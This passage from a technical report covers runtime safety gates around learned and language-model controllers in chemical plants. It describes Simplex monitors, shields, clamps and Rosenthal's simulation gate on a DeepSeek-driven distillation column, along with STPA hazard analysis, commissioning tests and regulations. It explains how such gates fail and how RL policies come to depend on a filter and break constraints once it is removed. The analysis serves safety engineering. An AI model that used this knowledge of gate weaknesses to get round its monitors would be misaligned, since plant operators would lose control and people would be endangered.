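Simplex is the classic form of this protection. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes three parts: a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that chooses between them. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car with a second steering wheel and a second set of brakes. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the safe controller doesn't have to do the same job as the learned one. On the distillation column, it might only keep pressure and levels within limits while the product goes off specification.

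The monitor has to act before the plant reaches a limit. Suppose the column's pressure must stay below 10 bar, and the fallback can add cooling that slows the rise by 0.1 bar a minute every minute. If the pressure is p and rising at r bar a minute when the fallback takes over, it will peak at

p + r² / (2 × 0.1)

If the pressure is 9.5 bar and rising at 0.2 bar a minute, it would peak at 9.7 bar under the fallback, so the learned controller can stay in control for now. If it is rising at 0.4 bar a minute, it would peak at 10.3 bar, so the fallback can no longer keep the pressure within its limit, even though the current pressure is still below it.

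*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways to find the safe states. Engineers can calculate them in advance, though this becomes intractable for large systems, or the monitor can simulate the fallback from the present state at every step. Both methods depend on a model. If fouling reduced the fallback's effect from 0.1 to 0.03 and the monitor's model still used 0.1, the monitor would approve the first case above, and pressure would peak at about 10.2 bar.

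A safety gate with a fallback can work very well where a simple recovery exists. In May 2016 an F-16 student pilot lost consciousness in a turn and the aircraft dived. An automatic system levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The primary controller was a person, but the check works the same way when software issues the commands. It also stays valid when engineers replace the primary controller, which is a large advantage for policies that need frequent retraining.

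Shielding applies the idea to individual actions. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) defines a shield as a function S that gives 1 for a safe action and 0 for an unsafe one. The shielded policy is

π_shielded(a|s) = π(a|s) · S(s,a) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. If a policy would raise, hold or lower the steam with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the shield forbids raising it, the other two become 0.75 and 0.25. If the shield forbids everything, a default action applies. An inaccurate shield can also discard the best safe action.

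### Clamps, rate limits and watchdogs

| Gate | What it does | How it can cause trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Clamp | Cuts each command to a fixed range | Cuts one half of a joint move |
| Rate limit | Restricts the change in each step | Delays the response to a large disturbance |
| Watchdog | Hands over if no new command arrives in time | Accepts a program that keeps resending an old value |
| Reference governor | Checks a setpoint change against limits, and may allow only part of it | Allows too much if its model is wrong |
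| Simulation gate | Runs a plant model forward and blocks a command that leads to a violation | Passes a series of steps that are harmful only together |
| Simplex monitor | Switches to the fallback near a limit | Switches back and forth |

Even a clamp can turn a good command into a bad one. In the earlier example of a joint move, the policy adds 2 tonnes an hour of both reflux and steam, which lowers the top impurity by 0.2 percentage points. If a clamp cuts the reflux increase to 1 but leaves the steam increase at 2, the impurity changes by 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.4 = +0.2 points, even though both flows are within their permitted ranges. Scaling both increases by the same factor, here one half, would still lower the impurity by 0.1 points.

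A watchdog matters most for controllers with variable response times, such as language models. In *From Detection to Action*, a simulation check returns each unsuitable recovery plan to the language-model agents with a list of its violations. If the agents find no safe plan in the time allowed, the safety system takes over. This is reasonable for rare faults, but if the same rule applied to routine setpoints every five minutes, and one reply in a thousand came late, the safety system would face about 105 extra demands a year. A conventional fallback controller between the language model and the safety system would handle those cases instead. Shou and colleagues cite a design of this kind, in which MPC or another stabilising controller takes over when a learned action is rejected.

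### Rosenthal's simulation gate

Rosenthal gives the most detailed record of how a gate fails on a process plant, though the plant is simulated. In the ungated runs described earlier, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the column's purity setpoints every five minutes. It beat MPC with fixed setpoints by a factor of 2.77 at reaching targets but was about ten times worse at rejecting disturbances.

The gate tests each proposal on a copy of the simulated column. It runs the copy 30 minutes forward, with the feed held at its current condition, and checks nine constraints on product purity, liquid levels, flows and actuators. If any constraint fails, the gate substitutes the last setpoints it accepted and logs the margin on all nine constraints. The gate contains no learned component, so an engineer can reproduce every decision.

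The safety gate greatly reduced the worst errors. At the high-feed operating point where the language model had drifted by adopting disturbed purities as targets, the gate cut the 95th-percentile error over ten runs from 11.46 to 0.77. At a second point, it cut that error from 9.48 to 0.60. MPC alone scored about 0.38 across the whole grid of operating points.

The gate did not stop the drift from starting, because each early proposal was harmless by itself. Suppose the target for the light component in the bottom product rises from 1 per cent by 0.3 points every five minutes, and the limit is 3 per cent. A gate that tests one target at a time accepts 1.3, 1.6 and so on up to 2.8, since the column is stable at each of these values. It blocks 3.1 but substitutes 2.8, the last setpoint it accepted. The gate therefore limited the drift without reversing it. None of the runs Rosenthal checked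 returned to specification within the hour, with or without the gate.

The gate sometimes even blocked the language model's own attempts to return the column to specification. These attempts accounted for 7 of the gate's 48 blocks at these two operating points in the first evaluation, but none of the 47 blocks in a repeat evaluation, so the problem may be rare. In the documented case, the simulation predicted an impossible negative flow. A gate that could approve part of a step might have let the column return gradually.

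Changing the prompt worked better than the gate. The added line mentioned earlier ended the drift, which had affected six in ten runs at the first point and five in ten at the second. With that line and no gate, the worst error at the first point was 0.126. A fixed clamp around the operator's specification would presumably have stopped most of the drift too, whatever the prompt, but Rosenthal's nine constraints did not include one.

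### A specification on the safety limit

Of the gate's 590 interventions, 534 occurred because its upper limit for the top product equalled the specification of 99 per cent purity, not because of drift. After many disturbances the MPC layer settled between 0.004 and 0.063 percentage points above that value, so the simulated future violated the limit even when the language model proposed exactly the right target.

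At an operating point with low feed, the gate rejected the first proposal, which was the specification itself, in all 50 runs. It had no earlier accepted setpoint to substitute, so it shut down the column every time. In separate tests without the gate, the language model had performed best at this operating point, with small errors and no drift.

| Effect of the intervention | Number |
|---|---|
| Replaced an off-specification proposal with the specification | 318 |
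| Replaced the specification with itself | 221 |
| Ended the run, with nothing to substitute | 51 |

The gate produced the benefit in the first row by taking the language model out of service. In three of the five scenarios at the normal operating point, it blocked 11 of the 12 proposals in every run, which left the model with no influence after the first five minutes. The error was the same as without the gate or lower, for example 0.061 instead of 0.198 after a drop in feed.

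Rosenthal prefers to set the operating target inside the limit by about the size of the overshoot, but the study did not test this remedy. Slightly purer product uses more steam but is seldom dangerous, so a plant might instead treat the purity limit as a quality target and keep it out of the safety gate. The conflict would be common because the most profitable operating point is often at a limit.

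The gate caught every proposal that was unsafe in its own simulation, but Rosenthal warns that this result follows from how the study defines "unsafe". The plant was also a simulation, so the gate's model was an exact copy of it apart from future changes in the feed. A real gate would have to work with an imperfect model.

Rosenthal tested the gate only with DeepSeek. Nemotron-3-Super was also worse than MPC at rejecting disturbances, but it completed only 33 of 800 runs that required reaching new targets, too few to support a conclusion about that task. DeepSeek failed in about 416 of its 800 runs on the same task, so its 2.77-fold advantage may be overstated. The comparison also left out nonlinear MPC and gain-scheduled MPC, either of which might have narrowed the gap.

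### Fixed priorities instead of forecasts

*A Systematic Approach to Multi-Agent AI from Advanced Regulatory Control Theory* (Nogueira and Skogestad, 2026) describes a design that protects the process without a forecast. Each feedback loop has its own language-model agent, which receives only that loop's variable, setpoint and priority. Fixed selectors resolve every conflict between the agents.

The order of the selectors sets the priorities. Skogestad (2026), in *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints*, works this out for a cow barn with a single fan. The carbon dioxide level should stay below 1,000 ppm, which may need a faster fan, and the temperature should stay above 5°C, which may need a slower one. Suppose the normal fan speed is 50 per cent, and on a cold day the temperature controller computes 20 and the carbon dioxide controller 46. With the more important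 limit last, the result is

max( min(50, 20), 46 ) = 46

so the air stays fresh and the barn gets colder. With the selectors in the other order, the result would be 20.

Nogueira and Skogestad tested the idea on a simulated dairy barn over four days. They used Qwen 2.5 7B, a small language model, running on a single consumer graphics card. Each decision came with a written reason for the logbook. In one version, fixed rules combined the agents' outputs. In another, a second language model, Claude, combined them at a slower pace, and the protection holds in that version only if fixed rules can still override Claude's output.

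A selector guarantees which agent's output is used, but not that the output is right. If the carbon dioxide agent wrongly returned 10 per cent on that cold day, the fan would run at 20 per cent and air quality would deteriorate, even though the selector was working as designed. Rosenthal's gate could catch this error because it checks a command's consequences, but it needs an accurate model to do so. On the other hand, an agent that receives a fixed setpoint has less opportunity to adopt a drifting measurement as its target. Nobody has compared the two methods on the same plant.

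The barn is also an easy case for conventional control. Skogestad's PID controllers and selectors handled a similar barn with an added heater at outdoor temperatures from 15°C down to −40°C, switching smoothly between limits. The language models may be useful for their explanations, but the reported results do not show better control. Selectors, though, tie each constraint to one valve or motor, and can make a problem look impossible when a multivariable controller such as MPC could solve it.

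### Switching back and forth

If a monitor returns control to the learned controller as soon as the plant is safe, the system can cycle between the learned controller and the fallback. Suppose the learned controller raises the pressure by 0.1 bar a minute, the fallback lowers it at the same rate, and the monitor switches in both directions at 9.7 bar. Control then switches at almost every sample. If the monitor instead waits until the pressure falls to 9.5 bar before returning control, each cycle takes four minutes, which makes 360 cycles a day. Widening the gap between the two thresholds slows the cycle but does not end it, because the learned controller still raises the pressure to the same limit. Bumpless transfer removes the jump in controller output at each switch, but it does not stop the cycle either.

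Traditional Simplex avoids repeated switching between controllers by leaving the fallback in command permanently once it takes over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes this rule and notes that relatively little research covers switching back. A plant that followed the rule could lose its learned controller to a single noisy reading. A compromise is to allow a few returns and then keep the fallback in command until an operator intervenes. NERC gave similar advice about turbine controls after the 2019 Florida oscillation, recommending a trip instead of endless cycling.

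Ordinary selectors are less dangerous than the theory suggests. Skogestad acknowledges that noisy measurements can make switching schemes chatter or even behave chaotically. A dead band or a minimum time between switches helps, but is usually unnecessary with good anti-windup. Industry has used switching schemes for over 60 years. But this experience comes from PID controllers, and a learned policy has no anti-windup unless someone builds an equivalent.

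A handover between controllers can also stall halfway. In Skogestad's simulated gas separator, one pressure controller adjusts a compressor to hold 70 bar and another cuts the feed at 71 bar. When the operator increased the feed, both became active and the pressure stuck near 70.5 bar for a while. The overlap slowed the feed increase but prevented an overshoot to almost 73 bar, so whether it is a fault depends on what the plant needs at the time.

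### Policies that depend on their filter

A safety filter is a gate that replaces an unsafe action with a nearby safe one. If it is active during training, the policy may come to depend on it. Suppose a filter caps a reflux setpoint at 22 tonnes an hour. Proposals of 22, 30 and 50 all have the same effect and earn the same reward, so training does not steer the policy toward 22. If someone later removes the cap, the policy may send the plant a setpoint of 50 tonnes an hour.

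*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) measured this on a simulated drone flying a figure of eight. The best possible score was 250. Some policies trained with the filter active and received a penalty proportional to the square of each correction.

| Training | Score with filter | Score without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
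| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

A heavier penalty removed the difference in average score, but every type of policy still broke constraints when the filter was off. The heavier penalty also made the controls smoother. A policy trained without the filter may keep issuing commands that the filter corrects, which causes chatter. Measured chatter fell from 16.4 with no filter or penalty in training to 3.0 with the heaviest correction penalty. It was 3.2 for a policy trained without the filter but with a strong penalty for violations, so much of the improvement probably came from the penalty.

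Penalizing an agent for blocked actions does not always prevent it from depending on the shield. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trained agents to play a snake game and deducted 100 points from some of them for each blocked action. With the shield off, agents that had trained without one still did better than the penalized agents. This may be because the penalty arrives well before the collision it is meant to prevent, so its purpose is harder to learn. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents and concluded that training with run time assurance "always runs the risk of forming dependence".

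A policy's dependence on a safety filter is harmless while the same filter stays in place. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained behind a filter can eventually perform as well with that filter as a policy trained to account for the safety constraints. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), policies benefited from a shield by learning to leave longer gaps between control actions, because the shield protected against the risk. They needed 1.27 to 1.84 times fewer actions than policies trained without the shield.

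In a plant, though, gates change when a technician widens a clamp, an engineer bypasses the gate for a test, or someone updates the model inside it. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) calls it critical to use the same gate in training and in service. Engineers can replace the policy without verifying the gate again, which is the advantage Hobbs and colleagues describe, but they have to retest the policy if they change the gate. Before removing a gate, engineers can first fade it out in simulation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) proposes applying the shield with a gradually falling probability, because agents that lose it all at once have come to rely on it too much.

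### Fallbacks that nobody has used

The Simplex architecture depends on a working fallback. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes both the fallback and the switching logic as certified in advance. But in a plant, that certification can go out of date. If the learned controller runs for three years, the fallback loops may hardly move a valve in that time, while exchangers foul and valves wear. Direct studies of this problem are hard to find, so the argument is based mainly on how control loops behave when the process changes.

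The legacy loop in the earlier delay example could tolerate a 1.96-fold increase in the process's response. If that response has doubled since an engineer last tuned the loop, the fallback is unstable as soon as it takes over. If the loop had been in daily use, it would have oscillated visibly more as the response grew, and somebody would probably have retuned it.

The learned controller may also have moved the plant to conditions for which nobody tuned the fallback. The right tuning can depend heavily on operating conditions. In Skogestad's barn, two of the controllers act only in extreme cold, when the fan runs slowly and the air responds up to five times as strongly to a change in fan speed. Tuning rules called for gains five times lower than in normal weather. Rosenthal's PID loops were tuned at one operating point, and the tuning did not carry over to feed rates 20 per cent higher or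 lower.

Even a well-tuned fallback needs a larger margin below the trip than the learned controller it replaces. The learned controller in the previous section cut the standard deviation of the column's pressure to 0.05 bar, so it could run at 9.75 bar, five standard deviations below the trip. If the fallback takes over at that setpoint and the standard deviation returns to 0.1 bar, the margin falls to 2.5 standard deviations, and by Rice's formula the pressure reaches the trip about six times a day. The handover therefore has to lower the setpoint to about 9.5 bar as well as change the controller. Lowering the setpoint takes time, and the handover may well come during an upset.

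*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace advance proof that the fallback is safe. This would help when the fallback's certificate is old, provided that the model used for the checks is up to date. Calculating the fallback's output in the background can reveal a dead sensor or a missing signal, but it cannot show whether the loop would oscillate, because the output does not move the valve. Testing for oscillation requires running the plant on the fallback from time to time, at the setpoints it would use in an emergency.

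On some units, such as the butadiene column at Yokkaichi, the fallback is an operator who adjusts the valves by hand. Operators gradually lose this skill while the learned controller runs the unit.

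## Hazard analysis, commissioning and rules

Gates, fallbacks and status signals protect a plant only from problems that somebody has foreseen. Conventional hazard studies are good at identifying how parts can fail, but in many of the incidents described so far, the important equipment worked as designed.

### Failures in which nothing breaks

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) lists the ways each component can fail and the effects of each failure. Fault tree analysis starts from an accident and works back through the combinations of failures that could cause it, often with a probability for each. Both methods suit pumps, valves and relays.

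According to the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), such methods assume that each component behaves the same way alone as it does in the whole system, and that no feedback loop connects the components, but a control system consists of feedback loops. In the earlier example with the ten-minute delay, the legacy loop and the new controller were each stable alone and unstable together. An FMEA would list a dead sensor or a stuck valve for each loop, and a fault tree would combine their probabilities into a small probability. But the pair oscillates whenever both controllers work, so more reliable equipment would make the oscillation more likely.

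Leveson and Thomas also give an example from Washington state's car ferries. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. When the ferries moved, the devices disabled the parked cars, and the service stopped until tow trucks could clear the decks, even though every car and ferry had worked properly.

Process companies also use the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team goes through the plant asking what would happen with more flow, less cooling and so on. A HAZOP can uncover interactions if the team also asks what the control logic will do in each case. The team that studied the batch reactor Kletz described did not ask that question.

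### The HSE study of 34 incidents

The best-known breakdown of control system failures by project phase comes from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. Its *Out of control* (2003) repeats the 1995 edition's incident analysis unchanged, so the incidents predate the learned controllers described here. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives the shares, which correspond to the whole numbers in the last column.

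| Phase in which the primary cause arose | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

FMLink concludes that about three-fifths of failures are present before operation begins. That figure matches the share from specification and design alone; adding installation and commissioning brings the total to 22 of 34, or 65 per cent.

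With only 34 incidents, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share due to specification would run from about 29 to 61 per cent, even if the incidents were a random sample. The figures also don't measure how often good specifications prevented an accident. But they suggest that testing a finished controller against its specification will miss many problems, because the specification may be wrong. For a learned controller, the specification includes the reward and the range of situations in the training simulator.

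### Analysing one temperature setpoint

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a four-step method that Leveson developed at MIT, treats an accident as a failure of control. Analysts look for commands that would be harmful in some situation, whether or not anything has broken, then work out what could cause them.

Suppose that every five minutes a learned controller writes the setpoint for the temperature at the bottom of the distillation column. A PID loop adjusts the steam valve to hold that temperature. A pressure override can take control of the valve through a low selector, and a separate trip shuts off the steam at 10 bar.

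The first step names the losses to prevent and the hazards, which are states of the whole system that can lead to them. Thomas, in *STAMP/STPA Intermediate Tutorial*, does this for a chemical reactor, where the losses are deaths from toxic exposure and economic loss. For the column, two hazards are enough:

- H-1: the pressure exceeds what the vessel can withstand.
- H-2: the column cannot make saleable product.

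"The steam valve sticks" is one possible cause of a hazard, so it does not belong on this list. Starting from causes would narrow the search too early.

The second step maps who commands what, and with which information.

| Controller | Command | Feedback it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Switches the learned controller on or off; chooses the loop's mode | Current mode, active limits, reason for the latest setpoint |
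| Learned controller | Temperature setpoint | Temperature, pressure, loop mode, which controller has the valve |
| Temperature loop | Steam valve opening | Temperature, opening applied |
| Pressure override | A smaller steam valve opening | Pressure, opening applied |
| Trip | Closes a separate steam valve | Pressure from its own sensor |

Drawing up this table can expose a fault, such as a selector whose status isn't wired to the learned controller, before anyone has imagined a particular accident. Leveson and Thomas also warn against assuming that lower layers will obey a command, which is the layering assumption again.

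In the third step, analysts take each command and ask how it could lead to a hazard. There are four possibilities.

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example for the temperature setpoint | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The learned controller does not lower the setpoint when the condenser loses cooling water | H-1 |
| Given when harmful | It raises the setpoint while the pressure override has the steam valve | H-1, H-2 |
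| Too early, too late or out of order | It raises the setpoint for a higher feed rate before the extra cooling is in service | H-1 |
| Stopped too soon or kept too long | It keeps a high setpoint, chosen for a heavy feed, after a lighter feed has arrived | H-1, H-2 |

Each entry describes the actual state of the plant, because wording such as "raises the setpoint when it wrongly calculates that the pressure is low" would mix the harmful action with one of its causes. Negating an entry gives a requirement, for example, that the learned controller must not raise the setpoint while the override controls the valve. Analysts keep an entry even if the trip would probably prevent the accident, because nobody would deliberately design a controller to rely on the trip.

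The fourth step looks for explanations. In the second entry, the learned controller may never receive the override's status. It may receive the status but not respond usefully, because its training contained no overrides. Or an override may begin and end between two five-minute readings. Connecting a signal would fix only the first problem. The second requires training on simulated overrides or fixed code that blocks the increase, and the third requires a record of overrides since the last reading.

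If the policy keeps raising the setpoint during an override, the increases accumulate as in the earlier reflux example, and anti-windup in the PID loop does not remove them.

Analysts also look for correct commands that have no effect. For example, the learned controller may correctly lower the setpoint as the pressure rises, but if an operator has left the loop in manual, the steam valve will not move, and no improvement to the policy would change that.

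Leveson and Thomas treat the tuning of a PID loop as an assumption about how the process behaves, so a change in the process can make a correct controller unsafe. A learned policy relies on equivalent assumptions in its training simulator. STPA prompts an analyst to ask what happens if those assumptions are wrong, but it doesn't calculate the answer. An analyst can see from a diagram that two controllers share a measurement, but needs loop calculations or a simulation to find that their combined gain of 0.18 is too high.

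Researchers have applied System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to learned and self-adaptive controllers. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) covers a neural network behind a safety monitor, and *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) covers systems that change themselves during operation. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) cites studies of autonomous ships, delivery vehicles and mobile robots.

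### Extensions for several controllers

Basic STPA examines one command at a time and considers other controllers' actions only if the analyst thinks of them, so it can miss two commands that are harmful only together. For example, raising the temperature setpoint and reducing the condenser's cooling to clean a pump may each be safe alone, but doing both could raise the pressure to the trip point.

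Placke (2014) extended STPA to controllers that separate teams may have developed without coordination. Placke used the unsafe control actions from the basic analysis to search for conflicts among three driver-assistance systems in a car, and found some that would have prevented the systems from working together on the road. *Integration of Multiple Active Safety Systems using STPA* (Placke, Thomas and Suo, 2015) describes a way to find such conflicts without examining every combination. This matters in a plant, where ten loops alone have more than a million combinations of modes.

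Kopeikin (2024) analyses unsafe combinations of commands directly, using STPA-Teaming, a technique for finding gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches of authority among controllers that work together. On the column, an MPC and a learned controller would overlap if both wrote the same setpoint. A gap could open after a trip if the learned controller suspends itself while the operator expects it to lower the setpoint for the restart. A transfer can go wrong when the operator takes over the temperature loop but the learned controller keeps adjusting reflux as if it still controlled the temperature loop too.

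An algorithm keeps the number of combinations manageable by grouping similar ones at a high level and adding detail only where needed. Kopeikin tested the technique on crewed and uncrewed aircraft flying as a team, so its value for a process plant still has to be shown.

### How STPA compares with conventional studies

Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison made, STPA found all the accident scenarios that fault trees, FMEA-type methods and HAZOP had found, plus many more, at much lower cost. They also report that in some cases the system had already had an accident that the analysts did not know about, and only STPA found its cause.

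These claims come from the method's developers, and the handbook refers readers to presentations at the developers' workshops instead of giving counts. Kopeikin's analysis likewise found causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. But a second study of any system has an advantage over the first, and Leveson supervised Kopeikin's thesis. In a stronger test, independent teams would spend the same number of hours analysing the same plant, looking for faults that the organisers had hidden in the control logic. None of these comparisons involved a learned controller on a process plant.

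The logical case for the method is stronger than the statistical one. An analysis that considers only component failures will miss hazards that arise when no component fails. Slides published by INCOSE, the international society of systems engineers, similarly note that a system can be reliable but unsafe, or unreliable but safe. Plants still need failure rates to decide how often to test their trips, so the two kinds of analysis complement each other. Engineers can also add unsafe control actions to a fault tree alongside hardware failures.

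A US Nuclear Regulatory Commission document suggests that the agency could use STPA to simplify its guidance on digital control systems.

### A test sequence with pass criteria

The scenarios from a hazard analysis can serve as a list of tests. CISA and its partner agencies advise owners to start on dedicated test equipment, move to more realistic systems that include real control hardware, and enter production only after sufficient testing, but they don't define "sufficient". The criteria in the column below are examples, and a plant would derive its own from its hazards and past performance.

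| Stage | What happens | Example of a pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Simulation with the real legacy logic | A copy of the plant's own control code, with its selectors, modes and anti-windup, runs against a simulated column | No trip in 300 simulated upsets; overshoot below 10% after a 1°C setpoint step |
| 2. Hardware in the loop | The real control hardware runs against the simulated column | Every setpoint arrives within its five-minute cycle; if one does not, the fallback takes over within a minute |
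| 3. Shadow running | The learned controller reads live data, but its setpoints go only to a log | The log contains every override and mode change; engineers can explain every proposal outside the usual range |
| 4. Bounded closed loop | The controller writes setpoints within 1°C of the operator's value | Temperature and pressure vary no more than before; the setpoint is at its bound less than 5% of the time |
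| 5. Mode changes and sensor faults | Operators switch the loop to manual and back; engineers falsify the learned controller's inputs | The valve moves less than 1% at each switch; the controller suspends itself within one cycle and waits for a reset |
| 6. Oscillation monitoring | Software watches the affected loops throughout normal service | No swing stays above twice its former size for three cycles |

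The first stage needs the plant's actual control code because a simplified version may omit the selector or timer that causes a failure. If the policy goes through 300 independent simulated upsets without a trip, the engineers can be 95 per cent confident that the chance of a trip is below 1 per cent per upset, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. At four upsets a year, that means less than one trip every 25 years on average. The calculation holds only if the simulated upsets resemble real ones.

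The overshoot criterion tests how the layers work together. In a simple second-order loop, 10 per cent overshoot corresponds to a damping ratio of about 0.6. The earlier cascade with the slowed inner loop overshot by about 30 per cent, so it would fail even though it was stable.

Shadow running shows whether the data connections work and whether the proposals look sensible. It gives almost no evidence about interaction, because the plant never responds to the proposals. The two controllers that were unstable together would pass shadow running, since only the legacy loop would be moving the valve. Operator-approved recommendations, as at Yokkaichi, give somewhat more evidence. A short period of shadow running may also contain no upsets, so engineers should replay recorded upsets.

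The narrow bounds of the fourth stage protect the plant but can hide instability. An unstable loop that hits a 1°C bound in each direction produces a steady, modest swing instead of a growing one, so the time the setpoint spends at its bound is a better warning than the size of the swing. If the test succeeds, engineers can widen the bounds in steps and repeat the test at each step, because larger moves may reach a valve limit or a region where the policy's output changes sharply. Alternating days with and without the learned controller gives a fairer comparison than setting one month against the previous one, when feed and weather may have differed.

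In the fifth stage, engineers can simulate a frozen or drifting sensor on the live plant by falsifying only the reading sent to the learned controller. The PID loop, the override and the trip still receive the true value, so the test does not disable the plant's protection. More dangerous cases, such as a lost trip signal or a shut cooling valve, belong in the second stage.

Oscillation monitoring should start with the first closed-loop test and continue throughout operation, because valves wear and somebody may retune a neighbouring loop. The swing in the unstable pair described earlier would double in about 72 minutes, which leaves operators time to act. Fast oscillations are harder to catch because an archive that stores one value every minute cannot show a four-second cycle like the one in Florida in 2019. The monitor therefore needs several readings per cycle.

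### Retraining as a plant change

Seven of the 34 incidents in the HSE study began with changes after commissioning. Retraining a learned controller is such a change, even though it doesn't alter the wiring or valves.

Chemical companies already have a procedure called management of change, which OSHA's process safety rule requires at US sites with large quantities of highly hazardous chemicals. Before changing a covered process, the employer has to set out the technical basis, consider the effect on safety, update operating procedures and obtain authorisation. The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", which meets the original design specification. Having the same inputs, outputs and purpose is weak grounds for treating a retrained network as a replacement in kind, because those features do not determine how the network behaves.

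A useful approval request would identify the new policy, its training data, its reward and the simulator version. It would also compare the old and new policies in the same large set of plant states and list the biggest differences, because an average can hide them. If the two policies agree to within 0.1°C in 9,990 states and differ by 5°C in the other ten, the average difference is at most about 0.105°C, but those ten states may be the ones just before a trip.

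Retuning the temperature loop, widening a clamp, moving an override's limit or replacing a gauge deserves the same treatment even if the policy stays frozen, because each alters the system that the policy acts on. The people who make these changes usually have no reason to think about the learned controller, so the plant's change form should include a question about whether a learned controller reads the affected signal or writes to the affected loop. The plant can pre-approve restoring the previous policy as an emergency step, provided that the loops, limits and instruments it relies on have not changed since it was last in use.

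A controller that learns continuously doesn't fit this procedure, because nobody can review every update. Plant staff can either approve fixed bounds and an automatic test for each new version, or keep the policy frozen between releases, which is much easier to audit.

### Rules in late 2026

The most specific official text on AI in industrial control is the December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners, which is voluntary. The agencies advise owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. They also advise owners to set thresholds at which the plant returns to non-AI control, keep a way to revert to conventional automation or manual operation, and add the AI system's new failure states to their safety procedures. They say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in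 such plants.

Human approval suits slow processes best. A setpoint that changes every five minutes would need 288 approvals a day, and an operator with several such setpoints would soon be approving them without much thought. The guidance also allows for other points of intervention, such as safety thresholds or a comparison with another sensor, but it gives no values for the thresholds. It notes that AI makes the system more complex and can couple actions more tightly, but its advice on compatibility mostly concerns data formats, protocols and delays. It does not cover windup, overrides or the combined gain of two controllers.

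Regulators commonly treat IEC 61511 and its parent standard, IEC 61508, as good practice, and contracts often require them, though neither is itself a law. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, and its 2010 edition recommends against using artificial intelligence to correct faults in safety software at SIL 2 and above. A learned controller that only writes setpoints normally belongs to the ordinary control system, whose design IEC 61511 largely leaves to the plant.

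IEC 61511 still limits what engineers may assume about that controller. Unless the control system itself meets the standard, they may not assume that it causes dangerous failures at a rate below 10⁻⁵ an hour, or about once in 11 years. They must also compare the actual number of demands on each safety function with the number assumed in the design, which would reveal an optimiser that had moved the column too close to its trip. Changes to the safety system need authorisation and an analysis of their effects. The standard addresses dependence between control and safety systems, mainly through separation, but gives no test for whether ordinary controllers work against each other.

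HSE's *Control systems* counts every element required to perform a safety function, including utilities, as safety-related. If a plant's safety case depends on the clamp around a learned controller, the clamp is safety-related by that definition, even if no one has rewired the plant.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, directly addresses AI and functional safety. It is a technical report, so it provides information but sets no requirements. It distinguishes AI inside a safety function from AI outside it that can still affect it indirectly, such as a setpoint optimiser. A follow-on technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is intended to turn this approach into requirements, but these are voluntary unless a law or contract adopts them.

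European law is stricter about machines than about process control. The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. It also requires machines with evolving control to stay within their defined task and movement space. Anyone who later makes a digital change that the manufacturer did not foresee can become legally responsible as a manufacturer if the change creates a hazard that calls for new protective measures. Retraining could count as such a change. The regulation covers robots and production machinery more clearly than it covers the setpoints of a distillation column.

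The EU AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in supplying electricity, gas, heating or water. Chemical plants are not on that list, and an optimiser with no safety role may not count as high-risk under it even at a utility. For high-risk systems, the Act requires risk management, logging, human oversight and resilience to errors that arise from interaction with people or other systems. The resilience requirement is the most relevant to layered control, but the Act does not specify how to test it. Under the original text, most high-risk duties would start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

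In North America, NERC's mandatory standards apply to grid companies regardless of the software they use, and require certified operators in real-time control positions. Its 2026 alert and draft standards concern data centres as electrical loads, not learned controllers that operate the grid. NERC's advice on conventional solar-plant and turbine controls may be its most relevant for such controllers.
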